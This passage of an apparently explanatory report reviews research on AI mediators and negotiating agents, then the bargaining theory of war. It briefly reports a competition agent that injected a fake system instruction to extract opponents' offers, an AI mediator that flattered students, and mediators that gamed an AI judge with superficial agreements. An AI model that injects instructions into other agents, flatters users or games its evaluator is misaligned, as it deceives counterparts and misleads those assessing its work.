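Critics also dispute why people liked the statements. In a letter to *Science*, *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) suggest that participants may have trusted the machine because it seemed objective, and that this trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the models. Sætra adds that people might judge the same statement differently depending on whether they believe a person or a machine wrote it.

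The DeepMind researchers worry about the opposite reaction, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output even when it is better. Aversion would have made the experiments understate the quality of the statements, while undue trust would have made them overstate it. A simple way to separate the two effects would be to show people the same statements with the labels "human" and "AI" assigned at random. The answer matters outside the laboratory because rival governments would probably not begin by assuming that an American company's model was objective.

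Spang and Coeckelbergh dispute the machine's fairness in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, an online response to the *Science* paper. Tessler and colleagues call the machine fair partly because it gives every participant's predicted vote equal weight. In the asylum discussion, someone whose family was waiting for a decision would therefore have counted the same as someone the policy would never affect. The DeepMind researchers have a partial answer in the Knight paper, where they say that operators can change the voting rule to amplify particular voices. But somebody would have to decide whose stake was greater, which is often part of what the parties to a serious dispute are fighting about.

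*Science* published the paper alongside a commentary by Nyhan and Titiunik, *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024). None of the seven experiments tested whether any institution would act on what the groups agreed, a gap the commentary's title points to.

Palomo Hernández also questions Google's interest in deliberative democracy and suggests that the research works as marketing, because people who see AI as good for society may demand less regulation of it. This is speculation about motives and does not affect whether the results are correct, but it is a fair reason to want someone other than the developer to repeat the experiments. DeepMind has published its questions and data, so others can do this.

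### Replications, newer models and lasting effects

No independent team appears to have repeated the main experiments with human groups. Later projects mostly take the result as a starting point. *Habermolt*, for instance, cites the finding that the machine outperformed human mediators, then addresses a different problem, the time people must spend reading and writing.

The closest attempt to rerun the experiments, by Blair and Larson, had no human participants. They built a version of the machine on Gemma 2, a small Google model from 2024, and varied the number of drafts it could choose from. A language model scored the results, with lower scores being better. The machine scored 15.54 with one draft and 15.55 with fifty, and did worse at most settings in between. A simpler method, which generates several statements and keeps the one with the best direct score, did better throughout. These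 results seem to conflict with DeepMind's finding that choosing among drafts by simulated election was the most valuable part of the system. But DeepMind had people judge the statements, and a language model's scores are a poor substitute for their judgments when the question is what people will accept.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the experiments with human groups and a 2025 or 2026 model. Today's models write and reason far better than Chinchilla, so 56 per cent probably underestimates how often a current system would beat the same amateurs. It is less clear that better drafting would bring opinions closer together, because the amateurs' winning statements seem to have done this about as well as the machine's.

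How long the convergence lasts is also unknown. The team asked for people's positions immediately before and after the discussions, and reported no later follow-up. Studies of other AI tools give some idea of what a follow-up might find. In *Beyond argumentation*, people who had a Socratic dialogue with an AI system moderated their political positions and gave more to causes across the party divide. A month later, the effects had only partly persisted, and they had hardly spread to issues outside the dialogue. Positions moderated most on abortion, where the two parties' supporters had agreed most to begin with.

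Persuasion fades even faster. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI system shifted opinions by 12.9 percentage points at first but by only 1.9 points at a later follow-up. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. If the Habermas Machine's eight points faded at the same rate as the AI system's effect, about one would remain. Mediation's effects may last longer than persuasion's, since members help shape the statement and nobody is trying to win them over, but no one has published a follow-up survey to test this.

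## Can AI mediate disputes in which the parties have something to lose?

People lost nothing by endorsing a Habermas Machine statement, but when a shop and a customer argue over a refund, every pound one gains comes from the other. Each has a reason to exaggerate what it needs and to hide the least it would accept, and either can walk away. Good wording helps less in this kind of dispute because the parties are arguing over who pays.

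Experiments on AI mediation of disputes in which the parties have something to lose are recent and small. AI mediators calmed people and proposed trades more often than untrained humans did, but the experiments have not shown that AI mediators produce more settlements.

### Positions, interests and joint gains

Negotiation researchers distinguish a party's position, which is what it demands, from its interests, which are its reasons for the demand. Roger Fisher and William Ury popularised this distinction in *Getting to Yes* (1981). Suppose a customer demands a full refund and has posted a bad review, while the seller refuses to pay and wants the review taken down. Their positions are incompatible. But the customer may mainly want the money back, while the seller may mainly fear losing other customers, and those interests leave room for a deal.

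Suppose each side divides 100 points between the two issues by importance. The customer gives 70 to getting the refund and 30 to keeping the review up. The seller gives 30 to avoiding the refund and 70 to having the review removed.

| Settlement | Customer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They walk away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No refund, review stays | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Half refund, review toned down | 50 | 50 | 100 |
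| Full refund, review removed | 70 | 70 | 140 |

Meeting halfway on both issues gives each side 50 points. If each side instead gives way on the issue it cares less about, both get 70, for a joint gain of 40 points. Negotiators call this kind of trade logrolling, and it depends on the two sides having different priorities. If the seller also put 70 points on the refund and 30 on the review, every settlement would total 100 points and no trade could help both sides. Researchers call a dispute with room for such trades integrative and one without it distributive.

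The best trade is obvious in a table that shows both sides' points, but real negotiators see only their own points. A mediator who meets with each side privately can spot the trade for them if both sides tell the mediator the truth.

### The refund experiment

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, came closest to a direct test. They recruited 164 people in the United States to play the seller of a basketball jersey. The buyer claimed to have received the wrong jersey, the seller thought the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. The two sides had to settle the refund, both reviews and who would apologise. Sellers spread 100 points over these issues to show their priorities. They received $3.50 for taking part and could earn up to $3 more by achieving those priorities. If either side walked away, nobody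 got a bonus.

Fifty-five of the disputes had an AI mediator, 50 had an untrained human mediator from the same recruitment site, and 59 had no mediator. The AI mediator consisted of two OpenAI models. After each message, GPT-5 mini rated the need to step in from one to ten, and if the rating was above seven, GPT-5 wrote to the parties. The human mediators received the same written guidance as the AI and could earn a bonus for good settlements.

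The AI mediator was better at calming the sellers. On a scale from 0 to 1, their negative emotion averaged 0.24 just before its messages and 0.18 just after. There was no reliable fall after the human mediators' messages, or at the points in unmediated disputes where GPT-5 mini would have stepped in. However, another language model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed moderately well with people's ratings of anger but hardly at all with their ratings of sadness and fear. For anger alone, the difference between the conditions fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

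The AI mediator also suggested trades far more often, at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. The humans tended to remark that both sides would have to compromise, whereas the AI proposed whole packages. In one, the buyer would return the jersey at their own expense for a full refund, and both sides would post neutral updates to their reviews.

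Such suggestions should help most when the parties' priorities differ. Hale and Gratch measured the room for trade as one minus the cosine similarity of the two sides' points, which is zero when the priorities match and rises as they diverge (about 0.28 in the example above). The AI mediator's advantage over the humans in total points grew with this measure, but the evidence was marginal. If there were no real effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 6 per cent of the time (p = 0.056).

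The parties walked away from 47 per cent of the disputes with an AI mediator, 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with a human one. These differences could easily be due to chance. But each condition had only about 55 disputes, too few to reliably detect a gap smaller than roughly 25 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect on settlement.

The largest weakness is that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, always played the buyer. Each dispute therefore had only one human party for the mediator to calm, and a language model may accept another model's proposals more readily than an aggrieved customer would. The mediators could also see how both sides had really allocated their points, which no mediator in a serious dispute can count on. The sellers could miss a $3 bonus, but they could not lose anything they already had.

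In an earlier experiment by the same group, human mediators handled disputes between people. Hale and Gratch report that mediators who acted more like a language model would have advised achieved better outcomes. This is encouraging, but the model did not advise anyone during the disputes, and easy disputes may have led to both good outcomes and predictable mediation.

### Preparing people for a negotiation

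Human mediators often talk to each party alone before bringing them together, to learn their priorities and help them think about the other side's. Many skip this step, called pre-mediation. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34 per cent had no substantive conversations with the parties before the session in civil cases, and 61 per cent had none in family cases. An AI system might be useful here even if it were no better than a human mediator, because the alternative is often no preparation.

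Bergen and Kraus asked 38 students to prepare for a quarrel with two fictional roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Each student talked for eight to ten minutes, 20 of them with a system built on GPT-4o and 18 with a professional mediator. One part of the system estimated the student's preferences, another held the conversation, and a third checked each reply before the student saw it.

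The students' trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 2.80 to 3.47 on a five-point scale with the AI system and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the human. Their confidence that the outcome would be good for everyone also rose by about the same amount in both groups, but their confidence in their own negotiating rose reliably only with the human mediator. The AI system inferred what students wanted more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the human mediators. That skill matters for finding trades, although here the system received input from only one party and had no information about what the other roommates wanted.

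It also flattered the students. About 37 per cent of its messages contained some affirmation, compared with 19 per cent of the human mediators'. Afterwards, students who had talked to the AI system rated the disputed issues slightly more important than before, by 0.20 points on average, while those who had talked to a human rated them 0.36 points less important. A negotiator who arrives more attached to every issue is harder to trade with. If a system did this to both sides in their private sessions, it could leave them further apart than before, even if they liked it.

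Bergen and Kraus then told the system to challenge vague answers and to ask what would happen if a roommate saw things differently. With 22 new students, affirmation fell to 17 per cent. Confidence in negotiating rose from 3.68 to 4.41, but the increase in trust was no longer statistically reliable, so some of the earlier trust may have been a response to flattery. Neither study included an actual negotiation, so it is unknown whether the preparation led to better agreements.

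### Where the benchmarks find weaknesses

Mediation benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) usually replace the disputants with language models, so researchers can cheaply run hundreds of disputes, including kinds that would be hard to stage with people.

Some of the lowest scores are for judging when to intervene. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CC-MEDIATION*, had GPT-4o-mini write 1,661 conversations in which people from different countries argue about values, such as what makes a good neighbour. For 158 of these, they asked six models to pick the turn at which a mediator should step in. The correct answer was the turn where the script had introduced the conflict. This was always one of turns three to eight, so a random guess among those six would be right about 17 per cent of the time.

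| Model | Correct turn, answering directly | Correct turn, after step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.8% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.3% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7% | 30.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.7% | 5.7% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 11.3% | 18.2% |

Most of the models tended to choose an early turn regardless of where the conflict began, and reasoning step by step made five of the six less accurate. But the models are small or inexpensive and about two years old, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. When Lee and colleagues trained the three smallest models on their conversations, accuracy rose above 91 per cent. This shows that models can learn the task, though these may have learned to spot a scripted quarrel rather than a real one. The scoring is also strict, because it penalises a model for choosing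 the turn before a row breaks out, when a human mediator who spoke up then might be doing the job well.

Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, tested newer models on harder material. They built 40 scenarios from real conflicts in eight areas, including business, healthcare and international disputes, and kept only those in which simulated parties failed to agree in three attempts without a mediator. The mediating model saw the public background and the conversation but not the parties' private priorities, which is more realistic than the refund experiment. Yun and colleagues scored how near the parties were to agreement from 0 to 1, then calculated how much of the remaining gap the mediator closed:

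Consensus gain = (score with mediator − score without) / (1 − score without) × 100

The best of eight frontier models closed, on average, about a third of the gap between the score talks reached without a mediator and the maximum of 1. For example, raising the score from 0.4 to 0.6 closes 33 per cent of the gap. Performance varied sharply with the disputants' emotional reactivity, cultural background and bargaining style, the number of parties and the length of their shared history. Because this measure compares mediation with no mediation, it doesn't show whether a skilled human would have closed more of the gap.

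Simulated success rates are much higher in ordinary civil disputes. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 972 Chinese cases from published books on mediation, including disputes over unpaid wages and quarrels between neighbours. The paper's own small mediator model, trained on these cases, resolved 91 per cent of its test disputes within 20 turns. But a language model judged whether disputes were resolved, and Wei and colleagues noticed that mediators sometimes exploited this by steering the parties to a quick, superficial agreement that left some of their claims unaddressed. They also found that the parties' attitudes improved less in disputes with more parties.

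Mediation can likewise calm a dispute without bringing it closer to resolution. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, collected 737 hostile Reddit threads and had language models write messages to defuse them. In simulated continuations, the users' language became less toxic, but they argued almost as much as before. The simulation tested only small open models as mediators, and another small model played the users. Still, the results resemble those of the refund experiment, in which the AI mediator clearly made the conversations calmer but did not clearly reduce walkouts.

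Results from simulated parties need checking against real people. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) describe mixed evidence on whether people respond to AI negotiators as they would to human ones. They suggest using large experiments between AI agents to explore the possibilities, and smaller experiments with people to find where those results are wrong.

### AI agents that bargain for people

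In other research, each side has its own AI agent and there is no mediator. In the terms used earlier, each agent is an adviser with authority to make the deal.

The largest experiment is a competition led by MIT researchers. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) had 278 people from more than 40 countries write instructions for AI agents. The agents then held 180,098 negotiations with one another over the price of household goods, a rental contract and a job offer. Another model rated how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pressing one's own case).

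Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals, though they earned fewer points per deal than colder agents. Dominant agents won better terms when they reached agreement but were more likely to end in deadlock. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes one agent, instructed to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, whose counterparts routinely walked away. An agent's manner therefore affected whether there was a deal at all, which is useful to know for reducing conflict. But the agents had nothing of their own at stake, and the competition rewarded designers partly for leaving the other side satisfied, which real adversaries may not care about.

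One successful agent in the competition cheated by sending its opponents a fake system instruction to list their offers, from opening to final, and promising that it would not see the answers. According to MIT Sloan, this trick would easily fool many AI agents. A mediator would be a more valuable target than a single negotiator because it may hold both sides' secrets.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), versions of the company's Claude model bought and sold personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, for a week in December 2025. The agents interviewed the employees beforehand, then haggled without consulting them. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods. Those who answered a survey afterwards rated the deals as fair on average, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

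Anthropic also ran three parallel markets in which no goods changed hands, and in two of them it randomly gave some employees a weaker model. Across all the markets, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. In one case the stronger model sold a broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker model sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant even-handed. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no reliable difference.

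If this holds in more serious disputes, a party could accept a bad settlement without noticing that the other side had better software. That might make agreement easier at first but cause resentment later, once someone found out. A shared mediator avoids this imbalance, but both sides then have to trust the same system.

There is less good evidence on AI assistants that only advise human negotiators. Bergen and Kraus mention a 2019 system that coached sellers during price negotiations and raised their profits by nearly 60 per cent. Most of that gain presumably came from the buyers, since price bargaining is distributive. According to the promotional description of a podcast, *AI meets Negotiation Expertise*, joint gains rose by 84 per cent in a simulation with 120 experienced business negotiators when both sides used language models. If correct, this result would be important because it suggests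 that assistants on both sides can help the parties find mutually beneficial trades as well as press their demands. But the figure deserves little weight until a full account of the experiment is available.

### Real stakes and two human parties

The evidence supports a modest use of AI mediators in private disputes. In a quarrel over a refund or a shared flat, where the alternative is an amateur mediator or none, a current system can probably keep the conversation calmer and suggest trades that the parties have missed. It is cheap enough to try, and the parties can ignore its proposals.

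None of these studies put an AI mediator between two people who were angry with each other and could both lose something they valued. In the refund experiment, an AI mediator worked with one person and one program. In the roommate studies, people prepared for a negotiation that never took place. The Claude market involved real property but had no mediator, and its participants were colleagues who had volunteered to trade and had no grievance to settle.

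A small claims court or an online marketplace could run such an experiment by randomly offering willing parties an AI mediator, a trained human mediator or the usual process, then recording how many settled and how many had kept to the settlement six months later. The experiment would also need to let the parties mislead the mediator, as people do when money is at stake. The refund experiment did not test this, because it gave its mediators the parties' stated priorities.

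Even a good result would not show whether AI can mediate between negotiators who answer to others, as they do in most political conflicts. The sellers, students and traders in these studies answered only to themselves. A delegate who makes a sensible trade between issues must defend it to people who weren't in the room and who may value the issue the delegate gave away.

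## Why do states and factions fight when a settlement would cost less?

A seller who walked away from the refund dispute gave up a possible bonus from settling. War poses the same puzzle with lives at stake, because both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of land or power the fighting produces. Political scientists long explained wars by asking what the attacker wanted. According to *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025), the question of why the two sides failed to strike a bargain has replaced that one in widely used textbooks.

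### The bargaining range

The basic model comes from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two states, A and B, both want something worth 1, such as a disputed province. In a war, A wins the whole province with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. The war costs A an amount a and B an amount b, whoever wins. On average, A therefore gets p − a from fighting and B gets 1 − p − b. A does better by accepting any share larger than p − a, and B does better by conceding any share smaller than p + b. Between those figures lies the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting:

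p − a < A's share < p + b

If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war for the province, and the losses from fighting would equal 10 per cent of the province's value for A and 15 per cent for B, both would prefer a settlement that gives A between 50 and 75 per cent of the province. For example, giving A 60 per cent leaves A with 60 per cent of the value instead of the 50 per cent it could expect from war, and B with 40 per cent instead of 25.

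The width of the range is a + b, the total cost of the war, so a deal is possible as long as fighting costs something. Greater strength moves the range without narrowing it. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.95, and A would get better terms but have no more reason to fight. The costs also depend on how much each side values the province. The same casualties are a smaller fraction of the province's value to a government that wants it badly, so the range shrinks.

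The result depends on only three assumptions. Leaders must accept that there is some true probability of victory, even if they don't know it. They must not be risk-seeking, so that a sure half of the province appeals to them at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. Fearon names Hitler as a possible exception. And the two sides must be able to divide the province, or to make up the difference with money or concessions on other issues.

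On this account, greed and hatred don't explain a war by themselves, because greedy and hateful leaders could still avoid the losses of war by settling. Lake and Wan point out that most pairs of states never fight each other, including some with real conflicts of interest. When a war happens, something must have stopped the two sides from finding a deal or trusting it.

### When one side can't prove its strength

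Suppose A is either strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. A knows which, but B doesn't, so A has private information. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, so a strong A can expect 0.7 from fighting and a weak A 0.3. B makes one offer, which A accepts if it is at least as good as war.

| B offers A | If A is weak | If A is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A accepts, B keeps 0.3 | A accepts, B keeps 0.3 |
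| 0.3 | A accepts, B keeps 0.7 | A fights, B averages 0.1 |

The high offer avoids war, but it gives away far too much if A is weak. If B thinks A is weak with probability q, the low offer brings B an average of 0.7q + 0.1(1 − q), which is more than the 0.3 it gets from the high offer whenever q is above one third. At even odds, the low offer brings B an average of 0.4, so it is a sensible gamble even though it carries a 50 per cent chance of war.

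A strong A would like to tell B that it is strong, but a weak A would make the same claim because it gains 0.4 if B believes it. B therefore has no reason to believe the claim. Fearon proves that in a model of this kind, under fairly broad conditions, statements that involve no risk or sacrifice for the speaker do not change the risk of war. To convince B, a strong A must do something that a weak A would be afraid to do, such as mobilising troops or making a public pledge that it would be humiliating to break, but such steps can themselves cause the war.

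Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A British proposal for a conference to mediate the dispute gave Germany's chancellor another opportunity to bluff. He pretended to go along with it because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. Fearon thinks this deception may have delayed a firmer British warning until it was hard for anyone to back down.

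The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows why even an honest state may keep quiet about its strength. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed them if they had simply claimed to be stronger, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined the plan.

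### When a deal won't survive a change in power

Uncertainty alone doesn't explain why wars continue after the fighting has shown who is stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) cites a count by Fearon in which 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. By then each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. The paper also points to Britain in 1939, where the government became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote a few days before the war, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

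Powell's alternative is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have both the reason and the power to break it. Suppose neither side has any secrets, and A's chance of winning a war is 0.4 this year but will rise to 0.7 next year and stay there. A war, whenever it starts, leaves each side worse off by 0.1 a year from then on. Both sides value a share next year at 0.9 times the same share this year, which economists call a discount factor of 0.9.

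If B fights now, it averages 1 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5 a year. If B waits, the most that A can give it this year is the whole province, worth 1. From next year A could secure 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting, so it will not settle for less, and B can keep at most 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.9, this year counts for a tenth of the total and all later years for the rest:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46

B therefore attacks, although a permanent split of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B would leave each of them 0.1 a year better off than war. A can't credibly promise to keep to that split, because next year it will be strong enough to demand more. Fearon points out that B goes to war to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect A to invade.

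The speed of the change is crucial. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.55 next year and reached 0.7 only the year after, B would wait rather than fight, because it could average about 0.51 by waiting if A conceded everything in dispute in the meantime. Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately.

German leaders in 1914 believed that Russia was growing dangerously strong. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but Fearon calls such a deal too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. Fear of Russia's growing strength made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not think it caused the war on its own, since Berlin hoped at first that Russia would give way.

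AI could produce both problems at once. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the model to a conflict between people and AI systems. He expects bargaining to be difficult because AI capabilities are hard to measure and may increase suddenly. Rival governments would face the same difficulty if military strength came to depend on AI. Neither would know how strong the other was, and each might fear that the other was about to gain a permanent lead.

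A commitment problem can also arise without a long-term change in power if attacking first brings a large advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does, and war costs each side 0.1 of the value of what they are disputing. A will hold back only if a settlement gives it at least 0.6 of that value, and B will hold back only if A gets at most 0.5, so no division keeps both from attacking. Fearon doubts that real cases are often so extreme, since the powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He suggests that a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range of settlements both sides prefer to war, which leaves less room for error on other matters.

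Sometimes the thing in dispute would strengthen whichever side holds it. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Either country would have lost less by going without the islands than by fighting a war. But the Finns feared that Stalin would use the improved position to demand more, so they refused, and the Soviet Union invaded.

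### Stakes that nobody can divide

Fearon accepts that indivisible stakes could in principle cause a war. A holy site or a throne, for example, seems to leave no middle ground between winning and losing. But he finds this explanation weaker than the other two, because states can pay each other, trade one issue for another or take turns. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have drawn lots for building contracts to avoid fighting over them. When a quarrel over the Spanish throne led to war between France and Prussia in 1870, probably nobody suggested that the candidates reign in alternate years. Fearon attributes this to political convention, since a throne could in principle change hands that often.

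Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war for a holy site. The two sides could instead draw lots with the same odds and avoid the destruction of a war. But the loser of the draw would still have an army and a reason to use it, so neither side could be sure that the other would accept the result.

The logic is sound, but it assumes that believers would accept a lottery for a sacred place, and many would probably consider the offer an insult. Powell cites work by Stacie Goddard, who argues that whether a territory looks indivisible depends on how leaders justify their claims to it during bargaining. If Goddard is right, a mediator might influence this cause of war through language.

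### Why civil wars are harder to settle

When two states make peace, each can keep its army behind its own border, so it could still defend itself if a surprise attack restarted the war. Barbara Walter argues in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that settling a civil war offers no such protection. To carry out a settlement that creates one government and one army, the rebels must eventually give up the separate forces they could have used to enforce it.

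This is a commitment problem in which the peace deal itself shifts the balance of power. The government may sincerely promise to spare disarmed rebels, but the rebels have to consider what it will do once they are helpless. Government leaders have similar worries about giving territory or army posts to people who were recently trying to kill them. Disarming in stages only partly helps, because there is still a point after which one side can't defend itself. Walter suggests that even a plan that is 95 per cent likely to be safe may seem too dangerous to the people who would die if it failed.

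Walter found that between 1940 and 1990, 55 per cent of wars between states ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with only 20 per cent of civil wars. Yet formal peace negotiations took place in 17 of the 41 civil wars Walter studied, and 16 of those negotiations produced at least a draft ceasefire. Many of the talks then collapsed, even where the parties had agreed on terms for the underlying issues.

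In Walter's account, the difference was whether an outside power agreed to enforce the settlement. Negotiations always succeeded when one did and usually failed otherwise. The guarantor needed its own interest in keeping its promise, enough force to punish either side, and a visible sign that it would act, such as troops already in place. In Angola, the UNITA rebels refused to start demobilising until a UN force of 12,000 had arrived.

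That record is striking, but it rests on a small number of settlements, and outside powers may prefer to guarantee deals that already look likely to last. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether forceful guarantees are necessary. There is less reason to doubt Walter's narrower point that fighters may agree on every clause of a treaty and still have good reason not to sign it.

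### Leaders who gain, and leaders who get it wrong

The model treats each state as one person who suffers all of the state's losses in war. In reality, soldiers and civilians suffer most of those losses, and a leader may benefit. In the first example, A needed at least 0.5 to prefer peace. If A's leader suffers none of the losses and expects the war to bring political benefits worth 0.2, the leader will demand at least 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. B will concede no more than 0.75, so there is no longer a range of settlements that both would accept. Fearon leaves such cases out of his analysis but considers them very important in practice.

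Pride can have the same effect on a whole country. In *The Past and Future of War* (2010), Lebow examined 94 wars since 1648 that involved great or rising powers and identified 107 motives among the states that began them. Standing, meaning a state's rank among other states, accounted for 58 per cent of these motives, security for 18 per cent, revenge for 10 per cent, material interest for 7 per cent and other causes for 7 per cent. Lebow assigned the motives himself, mostly from historians' accounts, and the results support his own theory, though he says he gave rival motives the benefit of the doubt.

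A defender of the bargaining model can answer that wanting something, including prestige, doesn't explain why the two sides fail to bargain for it. That answer is weaker if the prestige comes from winning a war, because a negotiated share of a province can't replace it and the assumption that fighting brings only losses doesn't hold. Lebow expects wars for prestige to become rarer because victory no longer earns the respect it once did.

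Other critics doubt that leaders weigh the odds as the model requires. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, Lake (2010) concludes that the problem in the 2003 Iraq War was that Washington and Baghdad both deluded themselves, not that they hid crucial facts from each other. Lake also faults the theory for leaving out domestic interest groups and the cost of governing a country after conquering it. Debs and Monteiro disagree, arguing that rational leaders who feared a coming shift in power could have chosen the same war. Both accounts can fit this well-documented war, which is a good reason to be cautious about explanations of older ones.

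Fearon concedes part of the critics' case, suggesting that errors of judgement may cause more disagreements about military strength than secrets do. If leaders reasoned as the model assumes, an enemy's refusal to back down should sometimes make them think the enemy is stronger than they had believed. In 1995 he knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revised their view of an enemy's willingness to fight.

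Leaders also start small wars that grow. Lebow counts nine wars since 1648 that drew in most of the great powers, and these caused about 90 per cent of the casualties in all wars involving great powers. He attributes six of them to miscalculated escalation, in which the attacker expected a short war against a weaker opponent but other powers joined in. The First World War began this way, with an Austrian attack on Serbia. Purely accidental wars seem to be less common, but subordinates have sometimes started fighting without permission, as Japanese troops did at Changkufeng on the Soviet border in 1938.

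### How often does each cause operate?

There is no reliable count of how many wars each of these causes produced, and part of the difficulty follows from the theory. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that if wars start because of things the two sides can't know about each other, outside observers can't know them either. Those observers then couldn't explain why one particular crisis led to war, because the outcome would look random to them.

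Researchers have therefore looked for indirect signs, such as how often the attacker wins, since a state that starts a war presumably expects to gain by it. Lindley and Schildkraut's *Is War Rational?* covers 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991.

| Period | Wars | Share won by the side that started them |
|---|---|---|
| 1815–1991 | 79 | 55% |
| Since 1900 | 47 | 43% |
| Since 1945 | 23 | 33% |

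Lindley and Schildkraut conclude that miscalculation has come to dominate decisions to go to war. The trend supports them, but miscalculation probably explains fewer wars than the figures suggest. Some of the wars that attackers failed to win ended in a draw. A state may also knowingly attack at poor odds if it expects them to get worse, as Japan did in 1904. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, may have launched the 1973 war against Israel without expecting a military victory, hoping to force negotiations over lost territory.

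Laboratory experiments can separate the causes more cleanly. In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), introducing a commitment problem sharply increased conflict between participants. When power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference. Playing a game for modest stakes is very different from deciding on war in a cabinet, but the result fits Powell's view that scholars had paid too much attention to private information.

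Different causes also seem to produce different kinds of war. In *Logics of War* (2013), Weisiger argues that leaders who expect an easy victory usually learn their mistake quickly and with fairly small losses, which makes a settlement possible. He traces the most destructive wars to deep mistrust of the opponent's intentions. A state that attacks to prevent its own decline tends to have ambitious aims and to keep them even when the fighting goes badly. Its enemy may then decide that the state is aggressive by nature, refuse to negotiate and demand unconditional surrender.

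This is compatible with Lebow's finding that most of the largest wars grew out of miscalculation, because Lebow explains how wars spread and Weisiger explains why they become so destructive. Both processes can occur in the same war, as in 1914, when fear of Russia's growing strength made German leaders willing to gamble and they misjudged who would fight.

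## What can any mediator change between enemies?

One cause of war is that each side keeps secrets about its strength and resolve. Private talks with a mediator may not reveal these secrets, because a weak government has the same reason to lie to a mediator as to its enemy. Its claim to be strong is no more credible when a diplomat or an AI passes it on.

Researchers reach different conclusions about when a mediator can overcome this problem because they make different assumptions about what the mediator knows and wants and what the two sides are hiding.

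### Why enemies may doubt a neutral mediator

Even when a mediator has good information, the two sides must believe what the mediator tells them. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) compares two attempts to persuade a government that its enemy would fight. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn General Galtieri that Britain would go to war. Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin gave Serbia's president, Slobodan Milosevic, a similar warning about a NATO invasion, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Both warnings were sincere, but Haig sympathised with Britain, while Russia was Serbia's friend.

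Kydd's model shows why even a neutral mediator might fail. Suppose A holds land that B claims. A can concede land worth 20 points, which B would certainly accept, or concede nothing and risk war. In a war, A would on average lose 20 points of land and suffer 50 points of damage. The mediator also counts a war as a loss of 50. The mediator has learned that B is probably bluffing and that there is only a 10 per cent chance it would fight.

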